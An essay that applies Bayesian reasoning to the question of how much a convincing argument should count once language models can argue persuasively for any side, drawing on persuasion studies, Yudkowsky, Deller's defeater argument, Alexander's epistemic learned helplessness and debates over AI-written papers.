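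The tone of the messages probably didn't help participants tell which answers were correct. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", than the human persuaders did, and that these words were associated with more agreement. Certainty is a useful cue when speakers are confident only about things they know, but here a coin toss decided which answer Claude would sound certain about.

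### Arguing for what the model would say anyway

A model may argue less persuasively when its assigned side conflicts with the answer it gives when simply asked. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this with four models and 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked each model for its view several times and in different wordings, and kept only the questions on which no model changed its view when the wording changed. In one part of the study, a single model then had three rounds to persuade a judge, who could ask questions and heard no opponent. The models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for the position they had given beforehand.

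This is not clear evidence of a truth advantage, because the questions had no agreed right answers and the judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, the judge gave the same answer to a question whichever side it had just heard in 78% of its decisions. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own leanings mattered a great deal. If language models tend to lean the same way, a model would win more often on its preferred side because the judge already agreed.

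Argument quality doesn't explain the result either. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those *against* the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. Nobody has shown that human listeners would respond as the judge did. Even if they did, the fact that an argument persuaded them would mainly be evidence of what the model would have answered, which they could learn more easily by asking it.

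### How large is the truth advantage?

When human listeners are unsure and models are free to make things up, the average truth advantage is close to zero. The confidence intervals in the conspiracy studies are consistent with an advantage of at most one point in Study 1 and 3.6 points in Study 2, compared with belief shifts of 12 to 14 points. These studies covered only conspiracy theories and people in the middle of the scale, so they don't show whether the same is true of, say, a medical claim that a patient firmly disbelieves.

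The advantage was larger in what people were willing to say in public. In Study 4, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model had argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. Even Claude and Grok raised the share who would publish a supporting post by less than nine points, an increase that could be due to chance. People may be more careful about a claim when their reputation depends on it. If real posts follow the same pattern, what people repeat in public is a somewhat better guide to the truth than what a model has persuaded them to believe in private.

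Where the experiments show that true arguments change more minds than false ones, the advantage is modest. The ratio was about 2.3 for very large shifts of belief and nearly 2 for quiz takers who had started with the other answer. A ratio of 2 would raise an undecided listener's confidence from 50% to 67%. In the quiz, though, much of the advantage probably came from people who already knew the right answer and kept to it. Someone who turns to a model because she knows little about a subject can't rely on such knowledge, so for her the ratio is probably much closer to 1.

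## How much should a convincing argument count when every side can produce one?

Current models can argue for a false claim about as persuasively as for a true one when the listener knows little about the subject. She can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to work out how much such an argument should still change her mind.

Call the claim H, and let C be the event that the listener finds the argument for it convincing. P(C|H) is the probability that the argument convinces her if the claim is true, and P(C|not H) is the probability that it convinces her if the claim is false. The theorem gives:

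P(H|C) / P(not H|C) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(C|H) / P(C|not H)

The left side is the odds she should give the claim once the argument has convinced her. The first fraction on the right is the odds she gave it beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio. If she starts undecided, her initial odds are 1, so her new odds equal the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that while good arguments are scarce, essays convince a reader of 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. She is three times as likely to be convinced of a true claim as a false one, so being convinced should raise her confidence in a claim from 50% to 75%. Once language models are available, essays convince her of 98% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.09, and being convinced should raise her confidence only from 50% to 52%. If she doesn't notice the change, she will remain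 75% confident in claims that are true 52% of the time.

An essay that fails to convince her, however, is now stronger evidence against its claim. If a writer who can defend almost anything can't make a decent case for a claim, something is probably wrong with the claim. When arguments were scarce, 40% of true claims and 80% of false ones left her unconvinced, so a failure lowered her confidence from 50% to 33%. With models, only 2% of true claims and 10% of false ones leave her unconvinced, so a failure should lower her confidence from 50% to 17%.

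But essays now rarely fail to convince her. If half of the claims are true, 60 essays in 100 left her unconvinced before the models arrived, and only six do now. Overall she is much worse off. If she believes every claim whose essay convinces her and rejects the rest, she would have been right 70% of the time before the models and would be right 54% of the time now.

This loss occurs as the share of false claims that convince her approaches the share of true ones. Greater persuasive power alone doesn't cause it. A writer who convinced her of 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones would be more persuasive than the writers she started with, but his ratio would still be 3. If essays convince her of 90% of false claims, though, the ratio can't exceed 1.11 (1 divided by 0.9), because they can't convince her of more than all of the true ones. If she started undecided, a convincing essay could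 then raise her confidence to at most 53%.

Real persuaders are a long way from that limit. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's arguments corrected about 41% of wrong answers and overturned about 22% of right ones, so most attempts failed whether Claude was arguing for the right answer or a wrong one. If an undecided listener hears such a persuader and isn't convinced, she should lower her probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 43%, not to 17%. The 17% figure also assumes that true claims almost always convince the listener. Someone who has already made up her mind will reject good and bad cases alike, so she learns very little from rejecting one.

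### Hearing one side or both

The reader of the school essays eventually saw a case for each side. The table uses the same invented rates and assumes that the short week either helps or harms. It also assumes that, given which of these is true, each essay's chance of convincing her doesn't depend on whether the other convinces her.

| What happens | Her confidence that the short week helps, when good arguments are scarce | The same, when models write the essays |
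|---|---|---|
| She reads only the essay in favour, and it convinces her | 75% | 52% |
| She reads only the essay in favour, and it doesn't | 33% | 17% |
| She reads both, and only the one in favour convinces her | 86% | 84% |
| She reads both, and both convince her | 50% | 50% |

If only one of the two essays convinces her, hearing both sides is still nearly as informative as it was when arguments were scarce. But that would happen only 12% of the time with models, compared with 56% when arguments were scarce. In most of the remaining cases, both essays would convince her, and her view would be the same as before she read them.

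She could do better by comparing the two essays instead of sorting each into convincing or unconvincing. If the true side got the better essay in 65% of pairs, choosing the better one would give her a ratio of about 1.9 and 65% confidence in that side, even if both essays had convinced her. The evidence so far on whether the true side does get the better essay isn't encouraging. Participants in the first conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them, though almost all the theories were false. A difference in substance, such as one essay explaining a result that the other can't, is probably a better guide than a general impression of strength. Asking the same model for five more pairs of essays would not give her five independent comparisons, since they would draw on the same training and much the same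 evidence.

People usually hear only one side, but a reader can still estimate how likely the opposing essay would be to convince her. When good arguments were scarce, the chance that the opposing essay would also have convinced her, given that the first one had, was 30%. A single convincing essay was therefore strong evidence, because it suggested that the other side had no comparable case. Now that models can argue convincingly for either side, the chance is 94%, so she should assume that the other side has an equally good essay and discount the first one before reading the second.

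Hearing the same side repeatedly should not reassure her. If supporters of the short week have nine times as much to spend as its opponents, she may see nine essays in favour for every one against. When each essay costs almost nothing to write, the number of essays on each side reflects how much that side wants to be heard.

### New facts and how the writer found them

A reader can predict that an essay she hasn't seen will be good, but not which facts will be in it. A fact she has confirmed still counts as evidence, and how much it counts depends on how the writer found it.

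Suppose, again with invented numbers, that results rise in 70% of districts that adopt the short week if it helps, and in 50% if it makes no difference. The essay accurately reports that results rose in five districts. If the writer had picked five districts at random and results had risen in all of them, the ratio would be 5.4, and a reader who began undecided should be 84% confident that the short week helps. If he had looked through six districts to find five favourable ones, the ratio would be 3.8, and she should be 79% confident. If he had looked through 20, he could almost certainly have found five whether or not the short week helps, so the ratio would be 1.006 and she should stay at 50%.

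So the same five true facts can be good evidence or almost none. To tell which, a reader needs to know how many districts have tried the short week and what happened in the ones the essay leaves out. Language models probably make this problem worse, because a columnist might look at six districts in an afternoon, while a model with access to the records could go through all of them.

The facts may also be wrong, since the methods that make models most persuasive make them less accurate, so unchecked facts deserve little trust. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain concludes that models influence people through volume and fluency rather than understanding. This seems to go beyond the data, because people who learn something relevant may have good reason to change their minds.

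Some facts are strong evidence no matter how selectively the writer searched for them. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, even if the person who found it spent years looking for one and ignored every white swan along the way. An essay that contains such a counterexample keeps its full force, as long as the reader can confirm that the bird is black and a swan.

What people already know limits what a model can successfully defend to them. Someone who has seen a black swan won't accept an argument that all swans are white, and no essay will convince a parent that her own child's school opens on Sundays. For claims like these, P(C|not H), the chance of a convincing argument if the claim is false, stays low however skilled the arguer is, so an argument that did convince her would be good evidence. Unfortunately, the people who are hardest to convince of a false claim already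 know a lot about the subject, so they need an argument about it least.

### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky wrote *The Bottom Line* in 2007, when only people could write such arguments. He asks readers to imagine all the possible worlds in which clever arguers write down their conclusions before arguing for them. Once the conclusions are written, the proportion of worlds in which they are correct is fixed, and no argument the arguers add afterwards can change it.

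dkl9's objection, that the arguer's success is still some evidence, concerns a different observation, so both can be right. Yudkowsky is considering which box the arguer argues for, and dkl9 whether he convinces anyone. Let A be the event that the arguer argues for box B, and C the event that he convinces his listener. The likelihood ratio for the two together is the product of two ratios:

P(A|H) / P(A|not H) × P(C|A, H) / P(C|A, not H)

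Suppose there are 100 possible worlds. The diamond is in box B in 50 of them, and the owner of box B pays the arguer more in all of them. The arguer then argues for B in every world, so the first ratio is 1 and his choice of conclusion is no evidence, as Yudkowsky says. But suppose he convinces the listener in 30 of the 50 worlds where he is right and in only 10 of the 50 where he is wrong. If she is convinced, she is in one of 40 worlds, and the diamond is in box B in 30 of them, or 75%, which makes her being convinced the weak evidence that dkl9 describes. If a model replaces the arguer and convinces her in 49 of the 50 worlds where the diamond is in box B and 45 of the 50 where it isn't, her chance of being right falls to 49 in 94, or 52%, so her being convinced is much weaker evidence, though still more than none.

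dkl9 adds that anyone who is easily convinced of false things is "convinced by the wrong things". The remark puts part of the responsibility on the listener. The rates of 98% and 90% describe a writer and a reader together, and the reader can change her half. She might refuse to call any essay on the short week convincing until it accounts for every district that has tried it. Many good essays would fail that test, but if more of the bad ones did, the ratio would rise. Raising her standards in a way that makes her equally hard to convince of everything would gain her nothing.

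A writer can improve the first ratio as well. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that people ordinarily reach a conclusion by intuition, look for reasoning that supports it, then check that reasoning and revise or discard whatever is defective. On this view, starting from the conclusion is fine, and bias does harm when it distorts the checking. If a columnist drops her piece on the short week when the figures don't support it, she is more likely to publish it if the short week helps than if it doesn't, so her publishing it is some evidence that the short week helps. A model that writes whatever its user requests doesn't drop arguments that fail such a check, and its user may not either.

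Yudkowsky wrote *The Bottom Line* mainly for people judging their own conclusions. That use matters more now that anyone can ask an AI to argue for what they already believe. Someone who thinks the short week helps and asks a model to explain why has settled on the conclusion before seeing the arguments. She will then read those arguments as new evidence, even though she would have made the same request if she had been wrong.

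### Deller's argument for pervasive defeat

The damage described so far is a matter of degree. Ari Deller, a doctoral student in philosophy at Cambridge, draws a more drastic conclusion in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026). He argues that the prevalence of highly persuasive AI arguments will undermine people's justification for beliefs they form through argument in general.

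Deller's argument starts from how developers train models, according to *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, McKenna's (2026) commentary on the paper. People can tell when something has persuaded them, so developers can train a model to persuade. But people often lack the knowledge or ability to tell whether an argument is right, so developers can't train as effectively for truth. Deller therefore expects models to become far more persuasive than humans without becoming correspondingly truthful, even if no AI company intends any harm.

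Deller calls an argument infelicitous if its conclusion is false or if it gives no good reason to believe its conclusion. A model that can argue persuasively for anything will produce many persuasive but infelicitous arguments. As these come to make up a large share of the arguments from which people form their beliefs, persuasiveness will stop being a good sign that an argument is felicitous. Anyone who has formed a belief because an argument persuaded her will then have an undercutting defeater for that belief. In his view, such a belief can't amount to knowledge even if it is true.

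Deller's argument depends on bad persuasive arguments being common, not merely possible, so it does not rest on the worry, raised by philosophers since Descartes, that any belief might be mistaken. He compares the situation to the diamond trade. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat, but in the 1990s manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, a stone that passes the same test. The spread of moissanite gave jewellers a reason to doubt the test that they did not have in the 1980s, when a fake that could pass it was only conceivable.

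McKenna accepts that there is a defeater but thinks Deller has misidentified its source. Moissanite ruined the test because there was so much of it, not because it passed the test especially well. Likewise, models that are only about as persuasive as good human writers can create the defeater if they produce enough arguments on all sides. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of the 400 convincing arguments in circulation have true conclusions. Models then add 2,000 convincing arguments that are no more persuasive than the old ones, and half of these have true conclusions. The share of convincing arguments with true conclusions falls from 75% to 54%. If readers can't tell which arguments people wrote, the human ones become weaker evidence too.

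The share of arguments with true conclusions can fall further when more than two positions compete. If models defend five incompatible positions equally often, that share is at most a fifth.

McKenna also objects that Deller's version depends on a forecast about future models. This is less of a weakness now, since Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, already describes AI as able to "decisively out-persuade humans". But a model that beats expert persuaders on ten policy stances may not be able to argue persuasively for every position. McKenna's version assumes less because it doesn't require a model to beat anyone, though it does require the extra arguments to reach people. A jeweller who buys all her stones directly from a diamond mine can keep using the old test however much moissanite other shops sell. Similarly, a reader should worry about the mix of arguments that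 reaches her, not the mix in the world.

Deller's conclusion is also less drastic than it first appears, because his definition counts an argument as infelicitous if it gives poor reasons for a true conclusion. Suppose that, of 100 persuasive arguments, 50 are felicitous, 30 give poor reasons for true conclusions and 20 have false conclusions. Half are infelicitous, but 80% of the conclusions are true. A reader who believed them might not *know* much, in Deller's sense, but she would usually be right. That is most of what matters to someone deciding whether to send her child to a particular school.

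### Does the argument undermine itself?

Deller's paper is itself a persuasive argument. If being persuaded is no longer a good reason to believe a conclusion, then readers persuaded by the paper have no good reason to believe that claim. dkl9 ends with a similar joke, asking "Well, are you convinced anyway?" after suggesting that the essay's author may have decided from the start that clever arguments count as evidence, which would make the essay a clever argument too.

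A reader who only half believes Deller's warning should still trust convincing arguments much less than she used to. Suppose she sees a 50% chance that he is right and arguments now convince her of 98% of true claims and 90% of false ones, and a 50% chance that he is wrong and the old rates of 60% and 20% still apply. Averaging the two gives rates of 79% and 55%, a ratio of 1.4. An essay that convinces her should then take her from 50% to 59%, compared with 75% under the old rates and 52% if she were sure Deller was right.

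She can also test the paper's warning herself. She can pick a few questions she knows little about but can look up, have a model argue for a randomly chosen answer to each, and see how often it convinces her of the wrong one. The result would be an observation about her and the model that doesn't depend on how well Deller writes.

The objection does succeed against the broader claim that no belief reached through argument is warranted, because if that claim were true, no argument could warrant believing it. Deller's reasoning supports the narrower claim that persuasiveness is no longer a reliable sign of a good argument. A reader who has examined his premises about training and the number of bad arguments can accept this without relying on persuasiveness.

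### Human arguments conflict too

McKenna suggests that Deller's argument may prove too much. Intellectuals argue for incompatible conclusions, so a fairly large share of their persuasive arguments must be infelicitous too. If that is enough to defeat beliefs based on AI arguments, it would also seem to defeat beliefs based on the work of philosophers and economists, which McKenna assumes Deller would not accept. The best reply McKenna can see is that people produce arguments slowly and with effort, which limits the supply of bad ones.

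Scarcity alone does not solve the problem. The moissanite comparison depends on the proportion of fakes, and slow production limits the number of bad arguments but not necessarily their proportion. Suppose philosophers have written 40 convincing essays on some question, 20 on each side. At least half have a false conclusion. If models add 4,000 more, divided equally, the proportion stays the same. A persuasive essay on that question was already weak evidence before language models existed, and it seems better to accept this than to try to avoid it.

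On another question, 39 of the 40 essays might be on the same side because hardly anyone could make the other side sound plausible. A convincing essay on such a question used to be a good guide. Adding 4,000 essays, split equally between the two sides, lowers the larger side's share from about 98% to just over 50%. So arguments may lose the most value as evidence on questions that looked settled, such as whether a well-known conspiracy theory is true, and the least on questions that intellectuals have always disputed. On settled questions, though, people generally have other evidence, including the agreement of those who have studied the matter.

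Slow production can help in two other ways. Writers who need a month to build a case may be more willing to spend it on a claim they think is true, and more likely to give up when the evidence goes against them. Critics also have time to answer each case before the next one appears. AI models remove much of the effort that discouraged weak cases, and McKenna stresses that they can produce far more arguments than anyone could properly scrutinise.

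Another objection to Deller is that people may not be so easy to persuade. Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for the evolved capacities that protect people from misinformation. Deller answers that if vigilance lets AI arguments through, his conclusion follows. If it becomes strict enough to keep them all out, he says, people will reject good arguments along with the bad and still lose the benefit of argument. McKenna adds that large numbers of arguments may overwhelm people's vigilance. Deller's two options leave out vigilance that stops more bad arguments than good ones. The quiz takers who became less willing to accept Claude's wrong answers, but not its right ones, seem to have had some vigilance of this kind. In such cases an argument's support is only partly defeated, and the likelihood ratio measures how much remains.

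### Listeners who can check

Deller's defeater undermines the inference from "this argument persuades me" to "this argument is good", so it matters less to someone who doesn't make that inference. The philosophy paper *Defeater Goes External* distinguishes two ways of undermining a belief. One is to discredit the ground for it, as when a reported white swan turns out to be another kind of white bird. The other is to leave the ground intact but break its connection to the belief, as when a biologist discovers that her sample of a species was too small to support a conclusion about all its members.

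Learning that models can argue for anything breaks a connection of this second kind, but it doesn't affect the connection between a study and what it shows. A reader who has read the study, understood its method and confirmed that the conclusion follows is like someone who has carried the red-looking object into daylight and no longer needs to rely on how it looked under the red lamp.

This does limit Deller's conclusion, but the exemption covers only the arguments a person has checked, not everything that person reads. An education researcher who has checked one essay on the short week is in the same position as everyone else when she opens the next forty. The same is true when she reads about pensions or vaccines, where she may not be able to tell whether she has checked an argument properly.

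Even in her own field, she could confirm that results rose in all five districts the essay cites, but she would still need to know whether the writer chose them from six districts or from twenty. If she has the results for every district that has tried the short week, she doesn't need the essay to work out whether it raises results.

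## Can a sound argument be weak evidence for someone who cannot check it?

A driver takes her car to a garage because it hums on the motorway. The mechanic wants £400 to replace a wheel bearing and explains why in a note. The hum gets louder as the car speeds up, but revving the engine doesn't change it. It also gets louder when the car turns left, which puts more weight on the right-hand wheels, and it stayed the same when he fitted different tyres. He concludes that a bearing on the right-hand side is worn. Suppose his observations are accurate and only a worn right-hand bearing could explain them all, so the argument is sound.

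The driver's sister is a mechanic. She knows that unevenly worn tyres make a similar hum and sees that the change of tyres rules them out. She can also lift the car and feel whether the wheel is loose. The driver finds the note as clear as her sister does, but the driver would have found it just as clear if it had left out the line about the tyres and so had not ruled them out. She would probably also have accepted a note that blamed the gearbox.

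An argument's evidential force depends on who hears it, even though its soundness does not. Suppose somebody tells the driver that she must accept the argument because it is sound. They are right that it is sound, but she can't follow their advice, because she knows only that the argument seems sound to her. She could follow a rule of accepting whatever seems sound, but that rule would also have led her to buy a gearbox.

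Now suppose the driver learns that the garage had a language model write the note. As with the school essays, this gives her less reason to be impressed by how well the note reads, but it doesn't make the note worthless. Her sister can still check the wheel, and the driver can still use the note to work out what to ask, such as whether the mechanic really changed the tyres. Academic referees can also make the mistake of treating a paper as worthless because a model wrote it. Daily Nous's *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees who suspect that a model wrote a paper to pause, because the suspicion may bias their assessment, and to remember that they could be mistaken.

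### Ten attempts in private

The driver may be a better judge than this. Suppose she spots the flaw in a bad argument 70% of the time and wrongly rejects a good one 5% of the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that true claims always come with good arguments and false claims with bad ones. She then accepts 95% of arguments for true claims and 30% of arguments for false ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/30, or about 3.2, so an argument she accepts should raise her confidence in the claim from 50% to 76%.

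But the garage could ask a model for ten arguments, test them on someone who judges as she does, and show her only one that passed. If the claim is true, at least one will almost certainly pass. If it is false, the chance that she would have caught all ten is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 3%, so at least one will pass about 97% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.03, and her confidence should rise only to 51%.

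The table compares her with an expert who catches 99% of bad arguments and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. Both start at 50%.

| Arguments tried in private | Lay listener's ratio | Her confidence | Expert's ratio | Expert's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 76% | 99 | 99% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 66% | 50 | 98% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 55% | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 51% | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.6 | 61% |

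With all ten arguments in front of her, the driver would find flaws in about seven if the claim were false and in fewer than one, on average, if it were true, so she could tell true claims from false ones almost perfectly. When the garage shows her only one, it hides nearly all of this information. Persuaders can already automate this kind of selection. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, had a second model choose among a small model's draft replies.

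These figures assume that the arguments are independent, so her chance of catching one bad argument is 70% whether or not she would have caught the others. If all ten had the same flaw, she would catch all of them or none, so ten attempts would help the garage no more than one, and the ratio would stay at 3.2. If this happened for half of all claims, and the arguments were independent for the rest, the ratio would be about 1.5. Ten arguments that one model writes for the same false claim probably share some weaknesses, so 1.03 may be too pessimistic.

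A listener's ability to catch bad arguments may depend on the subject. Someone who catches 70% of them overall might catch nearly all of those about her own work and almost none about ancient history. If she finds no flaw in an argument about ancient history, that gives her almost no evidence for its conclusion, even if it is the only argument the speaker tried.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

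In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander describes being unable to tell which arguments about ancient history were sound. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and it seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this continued for several more rounds.

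Reading other cranks changed his mind. Several had theories that seemed practically proven but contradicted one another, explaining Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. At most one of those four could be right, so in this field his sense that a theory was practically proven was wrong at least three times in four. He did not want to spend thirty years learning Near Eastern history, so he decided to believe the professors and ignore any further arguments, however good they seemed. He calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness.

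Alexander defends the policy in Bayesian terms. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, he should ignore how convincing an argument is and "stick with my prior", meaning the probability he gave the claim before hearing the argument. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. But he thinks most people would do badly if they acted on every argument they couldn't refute, because any politician or smooth-talking salesman could persuade them of anything. They protect themselves by refusing to be argued into beliefs that sound weird.

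The Bayesian defence is right, but it does not justify refusing to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right, as Alexander says he would. Someone who ignores an argument keeps the probability she started with, which might be 2% and not zero. A 2% chance of lead in her drinking water would be a good reason to test it.

The policy also has a drawback, which Alexander accepts. If someone hears seemingly unanswerable arguments for 100 strange claims, three of them true, and rejects them all, she is right 97 times. But one of the three true claims may be that there is lead in her water. What sounds weird to her also depends on whom she knows. Alexander points out that in some circles it is weird to believe that astrology doesn't work, so refusing to be persuaded can protect old false beliefs as well as keep out new ones. In his view, only people who never fully learned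 this helplessness can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

His example of doctors suggests a form of the policy with a smaller downside. They ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, until further studies and reviews confirm the results. This delays their acceptance of true findings but doesn't prevent it. However, it works only if somebody else examines the strange claims in the meantime.

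Alexander wrote before language models could argue well, and he applied his policy of learned helplessness mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. False theories used to become that convincing only when a gifted crank like Velikovsky argued for them. Models can make equally convincing arguments on obscure subjects that never attracted such a crank, so the policy may now make sense in many more fields.

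### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

Alexander relied on the professors because he could not judge the arguments. Yudkowsky's December 2007 post *Argument Screens Off Authority* argues that the speaker's authority hardly matters to listeners who can judge them. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener might think the geologist 90% likely to be right and the boy 10%. But if both then make equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

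Probability theorists say in such cases that one piece of information screens off another. If a sprinkler sometimes runs at night, the fact that it is night makes a slippery pavement more likely. Once someone can see that the sprinkler is on, knowing that it is night adds nothing. Yudkowsky's reasoning about experts is similar. True claims tend to have good arguments, and experts believe the claims because they have seen those arguments. For a claim H, a listener who has seen them too can ignore what the expert believes:

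P(H | argument, expert's belief) = P(H | argument)

Yudkowsky adds that the listener must know enough to follow the argument, since otherwise the technical parts are just impressive noises. Even when the listener can follow it, the speaker's authority still adds a little evidence, because an expert is more likely to have heard of evidence on the other side and may judge a difficult step using decades of experience that the listener lacks.

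In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that a text is better evidence that its view is worth thinking about if an expert human wrote it than if a model wrote exactly the same words. Daily Nous's *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his explanation of why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and thinks journals should reject AI-written papers. Readers have limited time, and outside their own specialities they have to decide how far to trust an author on details.

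Schwitzgebel thinks experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. An expert who approves text they asked a model to write loses much of this sensitivity, because it is easy to accept a phrase that is only roughly right. His argument depends on human experts still thinking better than models, as he says they do. If that changed, human authorship could become a reason for less confidence.

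The two arguments are compatible. Schwitzgebel agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, and Yudkowsky's equation applies to a listener who has understood the argument and checked its references. Someone who has only skimmed the argument has just an impression of its quality, so who wrote it is still evidence of whether it is good. Suppose that 50 of every 100 human-written papers that impress an editor at first reading turn out to be good, but only 10 of every 100 AI-written ones do. Knowing whether a human or an AI wrote a paper is then very useful to her before she checks it, but much less useful after a thorough check.

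There is some evidence of such a gap. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that manuscripts with very low scores on an AI detector were the most likely to be published. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen, but "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

Authorship can also affect whether a reader tries to check an argument. A Daily Nous commenter posting as Meme used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense after enough work, but no longer had that confidence with text from the model Claude. A reader without that confidence may give up on a hard argument before finding out that it is correct.

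### Publication and proof

The philosopher Dale Miller replied to Schwitzgebel that human authorship is a useful sign when he comes across an unpublished paper online. He thought the author matters much less once the journal *Ethics* has published a paper, because publication there is already strong evidence that the paper is worth reading. Another commenter, Grumpy Logician, answered that published papers vary greatly in quality, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the reviewers. Miller agreed that he would prefer a paper by a philosopher he respects, but he wasn't sure how much he should prefer a paper by a human he knew nothing about to one by an AI.

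Miller seems right about readers, but the journal's editors can't use publication as evidence when they are deciding what to publish. They need another sign of which submissions deserve a reviewer's time, and authorship might be one. The philosopher Eli Alshanetsky doubts that editors can use it fairly. Without a public way to verify who wrote a paper, he says, they will have to rely on authors' promises and their own suspicions, which favours people they already trust.

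Others think journals should judge the work alone. The ethicist Peter Singer, in an article that Your Democracy reposted as *why reject the best?* (2026), asks why a journal should reject an AI-generated paper if the best available reviewers approve it and its origin is disclosed. Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, proposes that a named person should answer for the content of each submission, whoever wrote it. The philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos, quoted in Bloom's *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, points out that a medical journal would be gravely wrong to reject a paper containing the cure for a deadly disease because an AI wrote it. These are good reasons to publish an AI-written paper that has passed a proper check, but they don't settle which papers should be checked.

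Matthew Braham raised a similar case in the comments on Schwitzgebel's argument. If an AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, he asked, wouldn't its proof be worth reading? Kris Rhodes agreed, but said that an editor would first see only a computer's *claim* to have solved the problem, and that this claim was not yet worth anyone's time.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran said someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI had told him that about 1,000 AI-generated papers had yielded several dozen apparently correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about. Only about ten of the papers were reportedly worth reading. If so, a mathematician who picked one at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a paper worth reading. But an easy way to test the proofs would let her skip most of the failures without knowing who wrote them.

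Braham later gave a real example. Levent Alpöge had used a Claude model to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and mathematicians had begun checking it. Braham saw no reason for philosophers to behave differently. Patrick Lin replied that philosophers usually have no comparable way to check an answer. Braham objected that they can check some results, such as a proof that two principles are equivalent. Both have a point, so authorship should count for less with the equivalence proof than with an essay on the nature of consciousness.

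### When an argument seems unanswerable

A listener who can neither answer nor check an argument can first test herself, as Alexander did by accident, by looking for arguments in the same field that support incompatible conclusions. If several of them also seem unanswerable, she has learned that she is a poor judge of arguments in that field and should believe roughly what she believed before. She can consistently admit that she finds no flaw in an argument and still not believe it.

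Someone who gives an argument little weight may still have good reason to act. Suppose the driver thought from the hum alone that there was a 30% chance of a worn bearing. If the garage chose its note from ten attempts, the note should raise that to about 31%. Replacing the bearing costs £400, and leaving a worn one in place would cost her another £1,000 in damage. If she replaces it at once, she has a 69% chance of wasting £400, an average loss of £276. If she ignores the hum, her average loss is £310. A second mechanic who can reliably tell whether the bearing is worn charges £30 to look, so she should pay him. The hum justifies the £30, because she would have had almost as much reason to pay it without the note.

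She should estimate the damage from a source other than the note, since a persuader can invent high stakes as easily as good reasons. Alexander mentions a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the threat is, he can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning, though he has also never met anyone who lives by it.

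If she can't check the argument with reasonable effort, she should avoid acting on it in ways she couldn't undo, such as stopping a prescribed medicine. When the claim would matter a great deal if true, she can also take the argument to someone who knows the field and ask what would show it to be wrong.

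## What happened where AI has already made good writing cheap?

Employers and journal editors can't try out every applicant or repeat every experiment, so they have long treated good writing as a sign of a good worker or a careful scientist. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made good writing much easier to produce, and several groups of researchers had data from before and after. Most of their evidence is about how polished the writing is, not how well it argues, but it comes from real decisions as well as experiments.

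### Costly signals

Economists call writing of this kind a costly signal, an idea that dates to Michael Spence's work in 1973. A signal distinguishes able people from less able ones if the less able find it harder to send.

Suppose getting a job is worth $100 to a worker, and each point of quality in a cover letter costs an able worker $10 of effort and a less able one $25. If employers consider only letters with at least four points, able workers spend $40 and apply. Less able workers would spend $100, as much as the job is worth to them, so they don't apply. Employers can therefore infer that a four-point letter comes from an able worker.

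Now a writing tool cuts the cost to $4 a point for able workers and $5 for the others. Everybody can afford a four-point letter, so it no longer shows who is able. Employers could raise the standard to 20 points, which would again cost the less able $100 and the able $80. The letter would again show who is able, but able workers would put in twice as much effort as before the tool existed. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, derives this result in a more general model, in which AI can leave people worse off even though employers still learn exactly who is able.

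No standard would work if the tool made letters equally easy for everyone to write. A higher standard also wouldn't help if employers couldn't tell a 12-point letter from a 20-point one.

A convincing argument can work as a signal in the same way, but a model can write either side in a minute, which removes most of the difference in effort between arguing for a true claim and arguing for a false one. Readers could respond by demanding much better essays, but that would help only those who can recognise one.

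### Cover letters on a freelancing site

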